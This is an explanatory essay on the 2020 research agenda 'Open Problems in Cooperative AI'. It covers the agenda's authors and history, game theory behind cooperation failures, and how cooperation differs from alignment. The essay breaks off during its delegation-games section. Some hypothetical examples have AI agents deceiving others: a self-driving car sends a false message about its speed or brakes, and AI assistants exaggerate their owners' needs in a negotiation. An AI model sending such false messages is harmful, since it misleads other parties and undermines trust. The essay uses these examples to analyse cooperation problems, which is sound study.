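# The 2020 research agenda "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"

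## What is the agenda, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, is a research agenda, a paper that sets out questions for others to work on. Its subject is cooperation, which it defines as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an organisation or a computer program. The authors used the name Cooperative AI for research in artificial intelligence that helps people and machines cooperate, and they wanted AI researchers to treat cooperation as a problem in its own right.

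Eight people wrote the paper. Seven of them (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) listed an affiliation with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Larson was also a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo. Allan Dafoe, the first author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. Dafoe is a political scientist, and much of the paper's account of why cooperation fails comes from the study of war and diplomacy.

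GovAI lists the paper as a "DeepMind Report". It has six numbered sections: an introduction, the case for the new field, the kinds of situation in which cooperation is possible, the abilities that cooperation requires, the harm that better cooperation might do, and a short conclusion. The section on abilities is by far the longest. The paper cites several hundred works, and most of the text is a survey of existing research, with open questions at the end of each topic.

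"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" proposes research questions and contains no new algorithm or experiments with agents. Almost all its new data comes from a count of citations, with keywords as a rough guide to each cited paper's topic. The paper uses this count to support its view that machine learning had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict. The agenda is therefore fairly judged by whether its questions were well chosen and whether the people who took them up made progress.

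GovAI's extended abstract, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, calls for a technically precise scope because the subject is so broad that the name might otherwise acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning" and be confused with terms such as "trustworthy AI" and "beneficial AI". It defines the field by its problem, arguing that for a particular situation and set of agents, it is fairly clear what would count as an improvement in joint welfare.

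### From draft to publication

The first draft dates from August 2019. From 4 June 2020, a much shorter statement circulated among people who might help organise a workshop, and on 1 September the organisers published it as a call for papers. The workshop took place on 12 December at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference, held online that year. The paper is dated 15 December and reprints the workshop statement as an appendix.

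The statement already has the agenda's outline. It names understanding, communication and commitment as abilities that agents need, and its fourth item is the devising and negotiating of "suitable bargains and institutions", which the paper shortens to institutions. It also lists exclusion, collusion and coercion as possible bad effects of cooperative skill, so that worry was there before the paper came out. (The version in the conference programme is shorter and leaves the bad effects out.)

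The workshop's entry in that programme, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), lists nine organisers. Four of them, Graepel, Dafoe, Larson and Bachrach, also co-wrote the paper. The other five included Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Graepel and Dafoe opened the day with a half-hour talk with the same title as the paper.

The speakers who followed came from several disciplines, according to the workshop page of the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020). Peter Stone, who works on robots and learning agents, spoke about teams whose members have had no chance to coordinate beforehand. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, spoke about the norms that cooperation depends on. James Fearon, a political scientist, distinguished playing a game well from designing a better game, and the agenda applies that distinction to institutions. The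 organisers accepted 26 papers, including one on bidding in bridge, one on voting records in the Israeli parliament, and several on computing equilibria, a topic that multi-agent researchers would have been working on anyway. This mix fits the agenda's description of the subject as work scattered over many fields. According to GovAI, the paper later led to a $15 million foundation.

### The four headings

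Dafoe and colleagues sorted the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings:

- Understanding: predicting what one's actions will lead to, and what other agents believe, want and will do.
- Communication: sharing information with other agents, which includes building a common language and coping with deception.
- Commitment: making promises or threats that others have reason to believe.
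- Institutions: the conventions, norms and formal rules that structure how agents deal with one another.

The agenda covers understanding, communication, commitment and institutions in that order, and each can help where the earlier ones fall short. Two agents who want the same thing may need only to understand each other. If several good outcomes are open to them, they may have to talk to settle on one. If their interests partly conflict, neither has much reason to believe what the other says, though a binding promise can provide one. Binding promises often depend on courts, reputations or some other arrangement that no single agent can supply.

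Road traffic illustrates all four, and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" returns to self-driving cars at several points. Suppose a self-driving car and a human driver reach a junction at the same moment. The car has to predict what the driver will do, which is a problem of understanding. Dafoe and colleagues note that self-driving cars that performed well among other self-driving cars have struggled with assertive humans, even those who only inch forward at an intersection.

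Now suppose that the second vehicle also drives itself. The two cars can exchange data far faster than people can signal with lights and hands, so they could agree on who goes first before either has to brake. But each passenger would like to arrive sooner, and a car could gain a few seconds by sending a false message about its speed or its brakes. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" mentions a commitment device that could help, a tamper-proof recording from the car's sensors. The recording could serve as evidence after an accident, and an owner who may have to answer for a false message has a reason to want honest ones. The cars don't have to negotiate which side of the road to use, because an institution already settles that, in this case a convention that people followed before it became law. The paper also asks whether more elaborate rules might help. Researchers have used auctions to assign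 paths to robots so that no two collide, and something similar might work for cars.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" illustrates the global stakes with larger examples, including peace, commerce and pandemic preparedness. The paper was finished in the first year of Covid-19 and uses contact tracing as a concrete case. Health authorities want to know who has met whom, while people would rather keep their movements private. Cryptographic methods can let the authorities use the information for contact tracing without seeing the rest, which makes possible an exchange that people might otherwise refuse. The example makes it plausible that failures of cooperation can harm the whole world, but it cannot settle the harder question of how much AI research can do about problems of that size.

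### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A reader needs some game theory to follow the agenda. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what all the parties do, and a game is a model of such a situation. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. It takes in everything that party cares about, which can include what happens to the others.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects in separate rooms. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Dafoe and colleagues gave it the following payoffs, with Row's number first in each cell.

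| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row plays D | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by half a point in both cases, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do. Column faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. Both players can see the whole table, so the outcome does not come from a lack of information.

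The outcome (D, D) is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If one player switched to C while the other stayed with D, the switching player's payoff would fall from 0 to −0.5. No other outcome in the table is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one player can gain half a point by switching to D. Self-interested players can settle on an equilibrium even though it may be bad for all of them.

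Economists describe how bad (D, D) is using the idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from (D, D) to (C, C) is a Pareto improvement because each player gains a full point. Moving from (D, D) to (C, D) is not, because Column gains 1.5 but Row loses 0.5. The players end up at (D, D), the only outcome in the table that allows a Pareto improvement, and they can both benefit only if they both switch to C.

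In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs in the four cells add up to 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the players can create or destroy value between them. Both prefer (C, C) to (D, D), but Row's favourite outcome is (D, C) and Column's is (C, D). A game like this, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, is called a mixed-motive game. The agenda emphasizes these games because they raise problems of trust and commitment that don't arise when everyone wants the same thing.

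The Prisoner's Dilemma is also the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, stated the idea as a set of inequalities; two of them, Leibo and Graepel, later helped to write the agenda. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for the cooperator in that case. A two-player game is then a social dilemma if

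1. R > P,
2. R > S,
3. 2R > T + S, and
4. either T > R or P > S.

The third condition is that steady cooperation must yield a higher average payoff than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being exploited. The fourth gives the reasons to defect. If T > R, a player may defect out of greed, to profit from the other's cooperation. If P > S, a player may defect out of fear that the other will defect. In the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma, R is 1, P is 0, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5, so both reasons are present, which is why it is such a hard case.

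Two other games that recur in the agenda each give players only one reason not to cooperate. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the motive for driving on is greed. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone does badly, so each may settle for a hare out of fear. A hunter who is sure the other will cooperate does best to cooperate too, so the inequalities cover slightly more than the everyday definition. The agenda's version of Chicken falls just outside the inequalities because 2R and T + S both equal 2 (R is 1, T is 1.5 and S is 0.5). This doesn't affect the agenda's argument. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still uses the inequalities, but applies them separately to each player to cover games in which the two have different payoffs.

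### Learning from reward

In the extended abstract, the authors describe themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it has done. Over many trials, it shifts towards the behaviour that brings the most reward in the long run.

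When researchers train several such programs in a shared environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do, so the programs are in a game even if nobody has written down a payoff table. One example is Gathering, a game from a 2017 study by Leibo and colleagues, in which two players move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Apples grow back some time after they are taken. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward in itself, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself.

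The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit, and trained the programs for 40 million steps. The programs learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for long, and less often when apples were plentiful or a hit achieved little. They learned this without being told to fight or share. Leibo and colleagues then treated the aggressive programs as "defectors" and the peaceful ones as "cooperators", played them against each other and calculated the average rewards, which formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

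In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt the same prey and both gain if they are close together at the kill. This game also produced the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet Leibo and colleagues found a change to the set-up that encouraged cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack. A payoff table is therefore useful for stating the problem but can leave out what determines whether learning agents will cooperate. Cooperation in Gathering is a pattern of behaviour over a thousand moves, not a single choice like C in a table, and it comes in degrees, so the researchers had to decide how much firing counted as defection. Each program also treated the other as part of its environment and did not reason about what the other was learning, a simplification that matters for the agenda.

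A program that learns from reward will pick up cooperative skills only if its environment rewards them. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" therefore calls for training environments in which these skills are crucial to success, hard enough to be interesting, possible to learn and possible to measure. It acknowledges that people who build social platforms and other tools for human use would see different routes to progress.

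## Why did the authors think AI needed a research field devoted to cooperation?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation matters in nearly every setting where AI systems will work, but that machine learning researchers had focused much of their multi-agent work on games that leave no room for it. They add that existing research on cooperation was scattered across communities that rarely spoke to each other. They conclude that AI researchers should aim for cooperation as they do for safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness.

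Few readers would dispute the first claim, that cooperation is important. Biologists describe the history of life as the formation of ever larger cooperative structures, from coalitions of genes to multicellular organisms to ant colonies. In 2005, the magazine *Science* listed the evolution of cooperative behaviour among the top 25 questions for the next quarter-century. Economists and political scientists study why people fail to reach arrangements that would leave everyone better off. Dafoe and colleagues add that a person without a community and its inherited tools and skills cannot achieve much, and that AI systems working throughout the economy will need to cooperate too. These are good reasons to study cooperation, but they don't show that AI researchers were neglecting it. To argue that, Dafoe and colleagues turn to the games on which the field had built its reputation.

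### Games with nothing to cooperate about

The most famous results in multi-agent AI came from backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all two-player zero-sum games. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" acknowledges that researchers had good reasons to start with such games.

Take Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If Row always shows heads, an observant Column will win every round. If Row picks heads or tails with equal chance, Row's average is zero whatever Column does, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Game theorists call the strategy with the best worst case the minimax strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, two minimax strategies together form a Nash equilibrium, so a player can find an equilibrium strategy by asking only what the worst possible opponent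 would do. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, state the theorem behind this as

max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = V.

Here x and y are the players' mixed strategies (the probabilities with which they choose each move), A is the table of Row's payoffs, and V is the value of the game. Row can guarantee an average payoff of at least V, and Column can keep it from exceeding V.

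This makes the player easier to design. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the solution in a time that grows manageably with the size of the payoff table. For games in general, finding even one Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems (PPAD-complete) for which nobody knows a fast general method (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023, *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*). The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are also interchangeable, so Row can play its part of one and Column its part of another, and the result is still an equilibrium. This isn't true of Chicken, which has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does. If each driver plays their part of the equilibrium that suits them best, neither swerves and they crash. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player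 zero-sum game is also guaranteed that no opponent can push the average result below V.

Hughes and colleagues, three of whom later co-wrote the agenda, also name two practical attractions of competitive games. Human experts are an obvious benchmark for a program's skill, and researchers can roughly rank games by difficulty using the number of possible positions, so they know what to attempt next. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which repeats the agenda's criticism, suggests that these games also appeal because a contest with a clear winner and loser is more exciting.

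A program with a worst-case guarantee doesn't need to know whom it is playing. It doesn't have to earn trust, judge a promise or find a compromise. The players in a two-player zero-sum game have no shared interest, so a program could master every such game without facing the problems the agenda is about.

Dafoe and colleagues say the criticism applies only to two-player games. With three players, two can usually gain by teaming up against the third. To test how often this creates a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 symmetric three-player zero-sum games, each with two possible moves, and held one player's strategy fixed. In 54% of the games, some fixed strategy left the other two players in a social dilemma, although only 12% of those cases met the stricter definition, which requires steady cooperation to yield more than taking turns at exploitation.

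In one of their examples, also called Matching, three players each choose 0 or 1. A player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing, and the two who agree split a prize of 1. If all three agree, each gets a third. Suppose one player always plays 0. The other two would do best if they both played 1 and took half each, but if only one of them switches to 1, that player gets nothing. Programs that learned by small adjustments ended up playing 0 from nearly every starting point, and so got only a third each. The agenda's complaint about zero-sum games therefore holds for chess and Go but would be wrong about a three-player game like this one, which can be useful for studying cooperation even though it is zero-sum.

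Team contests such as Capture the Flag are also a partial exception, since teammates have to work together. But teammates have identical interests and don't choose their teams, so they never have to decide whom to trust.

### How rare is pure conflict?

Dafoe and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the field's attention was lopsided. The first is a count of games in a taxonomy popularised by the game theorists Robinson and Goforth. The taxonomy covers games with two players and two moves each, and classifies them only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, with no ties. It contains 144 games, and the agenda reports some common interest in the "overwhelming majority" of them.

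We can put a number on that phrase by counting the games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes without ties. Each player can rank the outcomes in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Marris and colleagues explain that swapping the two rows or the two columns only relabels the moves, so each game appears in four tables and there are 576 ÷ 4 = 144 distinct games. In a game of pure conflict, Column's ranking is the reverse of Row's. There is one such table for each of Row's 24 rankings, which makes 24 ÷ 4 = 6 games. By the same reasoning, there are 6 games in which the two rankings are identical.

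| Kind of game | Tables | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure conflict | 24 | 6 | 4% |
| Pure common interest | 24 | 6 | 4% |
| Mixed motives | 528 | 132 | 92% |

Even 4% may be too high, because rankings don't show how strongly players prefer one outcome to another. Suppose Row gets 10 from one outcome and 9 from another, while Column gets 2 from the first and 8 from the second. Their rankings are opposed, but if Column can give Row 2 points to accept the second outcome, Row ends up with 11 and Column with 6, and both do better than under the first. The agenda makes the general point that a way to transfer value can create a common interest if payoffs are not perfectly opposed. Hughes and colleagues looked at the size of payoffs instead of rankings. They drew payoffs at random for 1,000 two-player games, measured how far each game was from having the same total in every cell, which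 would make it equivalent to a zero-sum game, and found that very few came close.

The result depends on the definition of conflict. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) tested learning methods on the same family of games, which has 78 members if games that differ only by swapping the two players are counted once. It classes a game as a conflict if the players disagree about the best outcome, and 57 of the 78 qualify. Both counts are correct, but the strict definition suits the agenda's purpose better, since two players who disagree about the best outcome may still have plenty to gain by avoiding the worst.

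A more serious problem is that these 144 games do not arise equally often in practice. The taxonomy lists what is logically possible but does not measure how often a firm, a driver or a software agent faces each kind of situation, and random payoffs have the same limitation. Dafoe and colleagues write that they "believe" pure conflict is also relatively rare in the real world. This is plausible, because even bitter rivals often share an interest in avoiding a ruinous fight, but the count of games does not establish it.

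The count also doesn't determine what researchers should study, because a rare game can deserve a lot of attention if it captures an important problem. The Prisoner's Dilemma is only one of the 144 games, which makes it rarer than pure conflict by this measure, yet the agenda calls for more work on social dilemmas. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning for language models that uses the same taxonomy, makes a similar criticism of game theory, which often concentrates on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a few other symmetric games although most possible games are asymmetric. The taxonomy does show that a method built for pure conflict rests on an assumption that almost any change in the payoffs will break.

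### What researchers cite

The second piece of evidence is what researchers cited. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest. They then calculated, for each of several fields, what share of its citations to multi-agent work went to each category.

| Citing field | Share of its multi-agent citations going to conflict games |
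|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | about 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

The share of conflict games was thus between two and a half and seven and a half times as high in machine learning papers as in the other two groups. This is better evidence than a list of famous programs, which anyone could pick to suit the argument.

This measure is still rough, as the authors say. A keyword can put a paper in the wrong category, and counting citations doesn't show why a paper was cited. A paper on teamwork among robots that cites a chess program for its search method would add to the conflict total. The agenda gives an example of such borrowing. Researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation, a method of learning from the moves that would have turned out better, for poker, and others later used it to improve results in mixed-motive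 games. So some citations in the conflict total may be to tools that cooperation research needs.

The citation figures support the claim that machine learning leaned towards conflict games more than neighbouring fields did. They don't show that it ignored everything else, since 10–15% of the citations went to conflict games and 85–90% went elsewhere. The agenda's own conclusion is about as modest, saying that the weighting "suggests" that reinforcement learning has underexplored other environments. The figures also can't show what the right share would be. Economics is an odd benchmark for a young engineering field that needs clear measures of progress. Hughes and colleagues concede that mixed-motive games have no standard measure of performance, which makes it hard to tell whether one algorithm beats another. Researchers who move to these games give up a clear measure of performance, which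 was one of the main things that made chess and Go productive.

### Why the authors wanted to start early

The agenda gives several reasons for acting in 2020, one of which is that machine learning had become good enough. Multi-agent researchers had known for years that agents who meet strangers in changing conditions must be able to learn, and progress in some areas had been slow because the problems were complex. By 2020, programs had become much better at handling images and language and at learning from reward. They had also mastered the major two-player games, so researchers were looking for new challenges.

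Dafoe and colleagues observe that many AI researchers were already turning to problems of cooperation. Reinforcement learning researchers were taking up Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, and Overcooked, a video game about preparing meals together. Others were studying alliances and tax policy, where people's interests partly conflict. This work supports the claim that the time was right, but it also makes a push seem less necessary, since the field seemed to be "naturally reorienting" without one. Dafoe and colleagues would presumably answer that most of the movement was towards games of pure common interest, which are the easier half of the problem. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* takes that view and goes further than the agenda, reserving the name Cooperative AI for work on artificial learners that achieve high joint welfare in social dilemmas.

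The other reason for haste is lock-in. Cooperation depends heavily on existing vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols, and these can hold agents in a bad equilibrium. For example, the first companies to sell software agents that bargain with each other might adopt a message format with no way to make a conditional offer ("I'll lower my price if you pay today"). Every later company would then have a reason to use the same format, because the other agents use it. Even if they all preferred a better one, none would gain by adopting it alone. Dafoe and colleagues want to avoid such traps and build agents that are "forward compatible" with later advances in cooperation.

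The mechanism is sound, but the agenda spends only a short paragraph on it and gives no example of a bad convention taking hold among AI systems. Later agents could also be stuck with a standard that researchers rushed into use before they understood the problem, so the argument is a stronger reason to do the research early than to settle on its results early. Even then, the authors qualify it with "all else equal".

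### A bet on conversations

Even if one accepts all this, researchers could still study cooperation within existing fields, so the call for a new field needs a further argument.

Dafoe and colleagues describe a research field as a bet about where productive conversations lie. They bet that some useful conversations about cooperation were not happening because researchers lacked a large common problem to work on, a shared theory and vocabulary, and deliberate efforts to bring different communities together, including some outside AI. They anticipate the objection that their subject is too broad, since it includes multi-agent research, human–machine interaction, market design and even translation software. They reply that it is a mistake to define a field by the existing fields it covers, and that it isn't very helpful to call biology applied chemistry and chemistry applied physics.

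The name "Cooperative AI" is part of the effort to build a field. Newcomers can see from it what the work is for, whereas labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "strategic interaction" only describe a topic. A name can affect who reads a paper and who funds it, and most fields in AI are named after something their researchers hope to achieve.

The bet on a new field could fail. The test is whether communities that had previously ignored each other began to use each other's results. A new workshop or a new label on old work would not be enough.

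### An old field with a new name?

When the agenda appeared in 2020, researchers had already spent decades studying how intelligent agents interact, in a field first called distributed AI and later multi-agent systems. By the early 2000s, they had produced work on auctions, disaster response, and automated argument and negotiation. A researcher in this field might well have felt that the agenda described their own career. Dafoe and colleagues credit this earlier work at length, and they discuss a paper by the computer scientist Sarit Kraus more fully than any other precursor.

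Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, proposed sorting multi-agent problems by five questions: whether the agents share a goal or each pursue their own benefit, whether their designers can agree on rules in advance, how many agents there are, whether people are involved or only machines, and what resources communication and computation require. The agenda acknowledges that these dimensions recur in its own scheme. According to the agenda, Kraus argued for studying mixed motives as well as pure common interest. Her paper suggests that this was already accepted, since it describes self-motivated agents as one of the two basic classes of distributed AI.

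She had also built such agents. In one project, information servers with competing interests had to agree on where to store new datasets. The servers took turns proposing an allocation, and the others could accept it, reject it or leave the negotiation. Every server did worse if agreement was delayed, and Kraus and her collaborators showed that simple, stable strategies led to efficient agreements without delay. In another project, a program called Diplomat negotiated with people in the board game Diplomacy, where players form alliances that nobody enforces. Diplomat had to allow for lies and broken promises. It looked for agreements that benefited both sides, because a neglected partner would be tempted to find a better deal elsewhere. Kraus reports that it played well over several games and had an advantage over its human negotiating partners.

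She mainly argues in her paper that AI researchers should borrow from other disciplines that study groups, which is very close to what the agenda recommends 23 years later. She had herself drawn on game theory, operations research, philosophy and the social sciences, and even modelled couriers as particles attracted to parcels.

Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, started from the premise that cooperation among self-motivated agents "cannot be taken for granted". Ten years later, Lopes and colleagues (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, called automated negotiation an active area of research and pointed to growing demand for systems whose agents have different owners.

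Other researchers were also writing about AI and cooperation in 2020. A footnote in the agenda mentions a research agenda from the AI safety community that dealt partly with cooperation, and a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research in the United States. In the white paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) called for a federally funded programme on "AI and Cooperation" that would bring in psychology, linguistics, law and philosophy. They gave more space than the agenda did to people working with machines, and asked, for example, whether an assistant that serves your wish for a candy bar rather than your plan to go to the gym is really cooperating with you. But they also discussed self-interested agents and how to design rules under which such agents produce good outcomes, and they credited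 Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994), a book on conventions for negotiation between computers. The white paper makes it harder to present the agenda as a unique insight. But the two papers shared no authors, so the fact that both groups saw much the same gap in research at almost the same time is some evidence that the gap was real.

The authors' reply to the charge of renaming is that Cooperative AI would emphasise different problems. It would point away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas, and would try harder to build theory that fits with the other sciences of cooperation. GovAI's extended abstract says that the aim is "not merely to construct an umbrella term". (They draw a separate line between their field and AI alignment, the effort to make a machine want what its user intends.)

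This is a weak reply to multi-agent researchers, because the community the authors might seem to be renaming hardly had the imbalance they describe. Kraus was already working on mixed motives and borrowing from other sciences in the 1990s. The agenda's own citation figures put multi-agent research outside machine learning at 4%, much closer to economics than to reinforcement learning.

The evidence supports "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" much better as a message to machine learning researchers than as a case for founding a field. Those researchers had methods that earlier work on cooperation lacked, and by the same figures they focused most on conflict. The problems in the agenda were old, but it could bring in new people with much stronger learning algorithms to work on them.

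## Who is meant to cooperate with whom, and how does this differ from alignment?

Dafoe and colleagues want the field to improve cooperation among humans, machines, and organisations such as firms and states. They expect machines to cooperate differently from people. Two programs can exchange more data than two people, respond more closely to each other's strategies and keep more strictly to rational choice. Programs may also develop a language that people struggle to interpret, or work well only with partners who behave in a particular way. Cooperation also varies among people, for example between children and adults.

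An illustration in the paper shows six configurations:

- Two people cooperate directly.
- Two people cooperate with the help of a tool, such as translation software.
- A person relies on an AI agent, such as an assistant that answers email, and needs it to be safe and aligned.
- Two people each have an AI agent, and more and more of the cooperation takes place between the agents, as it might between fully self-driving cars.
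- A planner improves a policy or a piece of social infrastructure, such as a social media platform, for a whole population.
- Organisations cooperate with each other while facing cooperation problems of their own inside.

### The three targets

The *Nature* commentary "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", which the Cooperative AI Foundation dates to 4 May 2021, divides cooperation into machines with machines, machines with people, and people with people. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" mentions these pairings in passing, along with "more complex constellations", but does not organise its argument around them.

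The commentary has six authors. Four of them, Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, also wrote the 2020 paper, along with Hughes, Collins, McKee and Leibo, who are not credited on the commentary. The other two, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, took part in the 2020 workshop.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the commentary in his *Alignment Newsletter* and gave examples of each kind of cooperation. His examples of machines cooperating with machines were Hanabi and Diplomacy. The two games pose very different problems, since only Diplomacy players have a reason to betray each other.

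The central example of cooperation between machines and people is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the goal from what the person says and does. A kitchen robot might notice that you always put sharp knives out of a child's reach, and start doing the same. If it serves a whole household, it also has to understand the household's norms.

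Machine translation is the example of AI helping people cooperate with each other. It lets two people trade or settle a dispute when they share no language, though the software has no stake in the conversation. Shah says the first two targets are almost special cases of this one, because a machine that cooperates well presumably does so on behalf of some person.

In the commentary, the six authors also argue for the field as a whole. According to Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they pointed out that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but understand little about them. They thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so they called for work on cooperative games, norms and behaviour, and social tools.

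The help AI gives people is often less simple than translation, because a tool can also change how its users treat each other. Jonker (2023), in *Automation, Alignment, and the Cooperative Interface*, gives the example of a road junction, where turn signals, clear windscreens and the choice between traffic lights and a four-way stop all affect how drivers cooperate. A four-way stop demands more attention, but it might also give drivers practice in being considerate. Similarly, AI at work may raise output by reducing the need for colleagues to cooperate, and so deprive them of practice at getting on with strangers, which Jonker thinks citizens need. He offers this as a conjecture for research. Dafoe and colleagues also note early evidence that an artificial agent can substantially change how a human group behaves.

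### One driver or all the traffic

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the individual perspective, which is about achieving one party's goals in a setting with other parties, from the planner perspective, which is about the welfare of a whole population. At a road junction, for example, each driver mainly wants to get home, while the junction's designer is thinking about all the drivers.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates the difference between cooperation and alignment with two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. Suppose each passenger's payoffs are the same as their car's.

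| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes A | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes B | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get a payoff of 3. If they took turns, each would average 4. From the individual perspective, the problem is how one car can reach an arrangement like this with the other. In the methods used, an agent optimises its own choices while allowing for how others will respond.

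A planner can instead change the rules so that any car on the autobahn must pay 2 to the other car. If both take the autobahn, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. If they split up, the car on the autobahn gets 6 − 2 = 4 and the other gets 2 + 2 = 4. Each car now does best on the road the other doesn't take. They still have to settle who takes which road, but each gets 4 either way.

With two cars, the planner can work this out by hand. Dafoe and colleagues compare the task for a large population to statistical physics, because the planner has to study how individual choices settle into a pattern and what would improve it. The planner's tools are policies, institutions and centralised mechanisms.

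The two perspectives overlap. A good planner has to know what individuals want, and a skilled individual may have to think like a planner to see which change would benefit everyone. The agenda does not settle which notion of social welfare the planner should use, and the choice can matter a great deal. For example, if a planner ordered one car onto each road without the payment, the total would rise from 6 to 8, but the car on the beachfront would get 2 instead of 3.

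### Vertical and horizontal coordination

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Dafoe and colleagues describe the relationship between a principal and a machine as vertical, because the principal's wishes take priority. AI alignment is therefore a vertical coordination problem. A horizontal coordination problem arises between two or more principals whose preferences all count, and the authors place these problems at "the heart of Cooperative AI". (*Out of Control* and some other writing on AI use the same words differently: *Out of Control* (2025) calls alignment vertical within one AI system and horizontal between systems.)

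Alignment researchers try to shape a machine's preferences, whereas the agenda takes the parties' fundamental preferences as given and focuses on how they can do better together. If alignment succeeds, the machine and its principal have no conflict left, which Dafoe and colleagues call an edge case among cooperation problems. The agenda also leaves to alignment researchers most of the work on controlling a machine when alignment fails. Dafoe and colleagues regard the two efforts as complementary.

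Suppose two rival builders on neighbouring sites each have an AI assistant that wants exactly what its owner wants and makes no mistakes. The assistants negotiate over sharing a crane, and each can either report truthfully when its owner needs it or claim that its owner needs it almost every day. If both tell the truth, the schedules fit together and each builder gains 1. If only one exaggerates, its owner has the crane whenever convenient and gains 1.5, while the other pays idle workers and loses 0.5. If both exaggerate, they reach no deal, each builder hires a crane alone, and neither gains anything.

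These are the payoffs of the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma. Each assistant serves its owner best by exaggerating, so both builders get 0 when they could have had 1. Neither has grounds to complain about their own assistant, because switching to a truthful one would lower that builder's payoff by another half point. More loyalty can't help because the assistants are already perfectly loyal, but a contract that punished false claims could.

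### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues formalized this contrast using delegation games, in which each principal has one agent and the agents make all the moves. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal would wish, and a cooperation failure occurs when the agents do not work well together. Either failure can come from the wrong preferences or from a lack of ability, so there are four things to measure.

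| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely do the agent's preferences match its principal's? | How well does the agent respond to what the others do? |
| Cooperation | How similar are the agents' preferences? | How much of the loss from selfish play do the agents avoid? |

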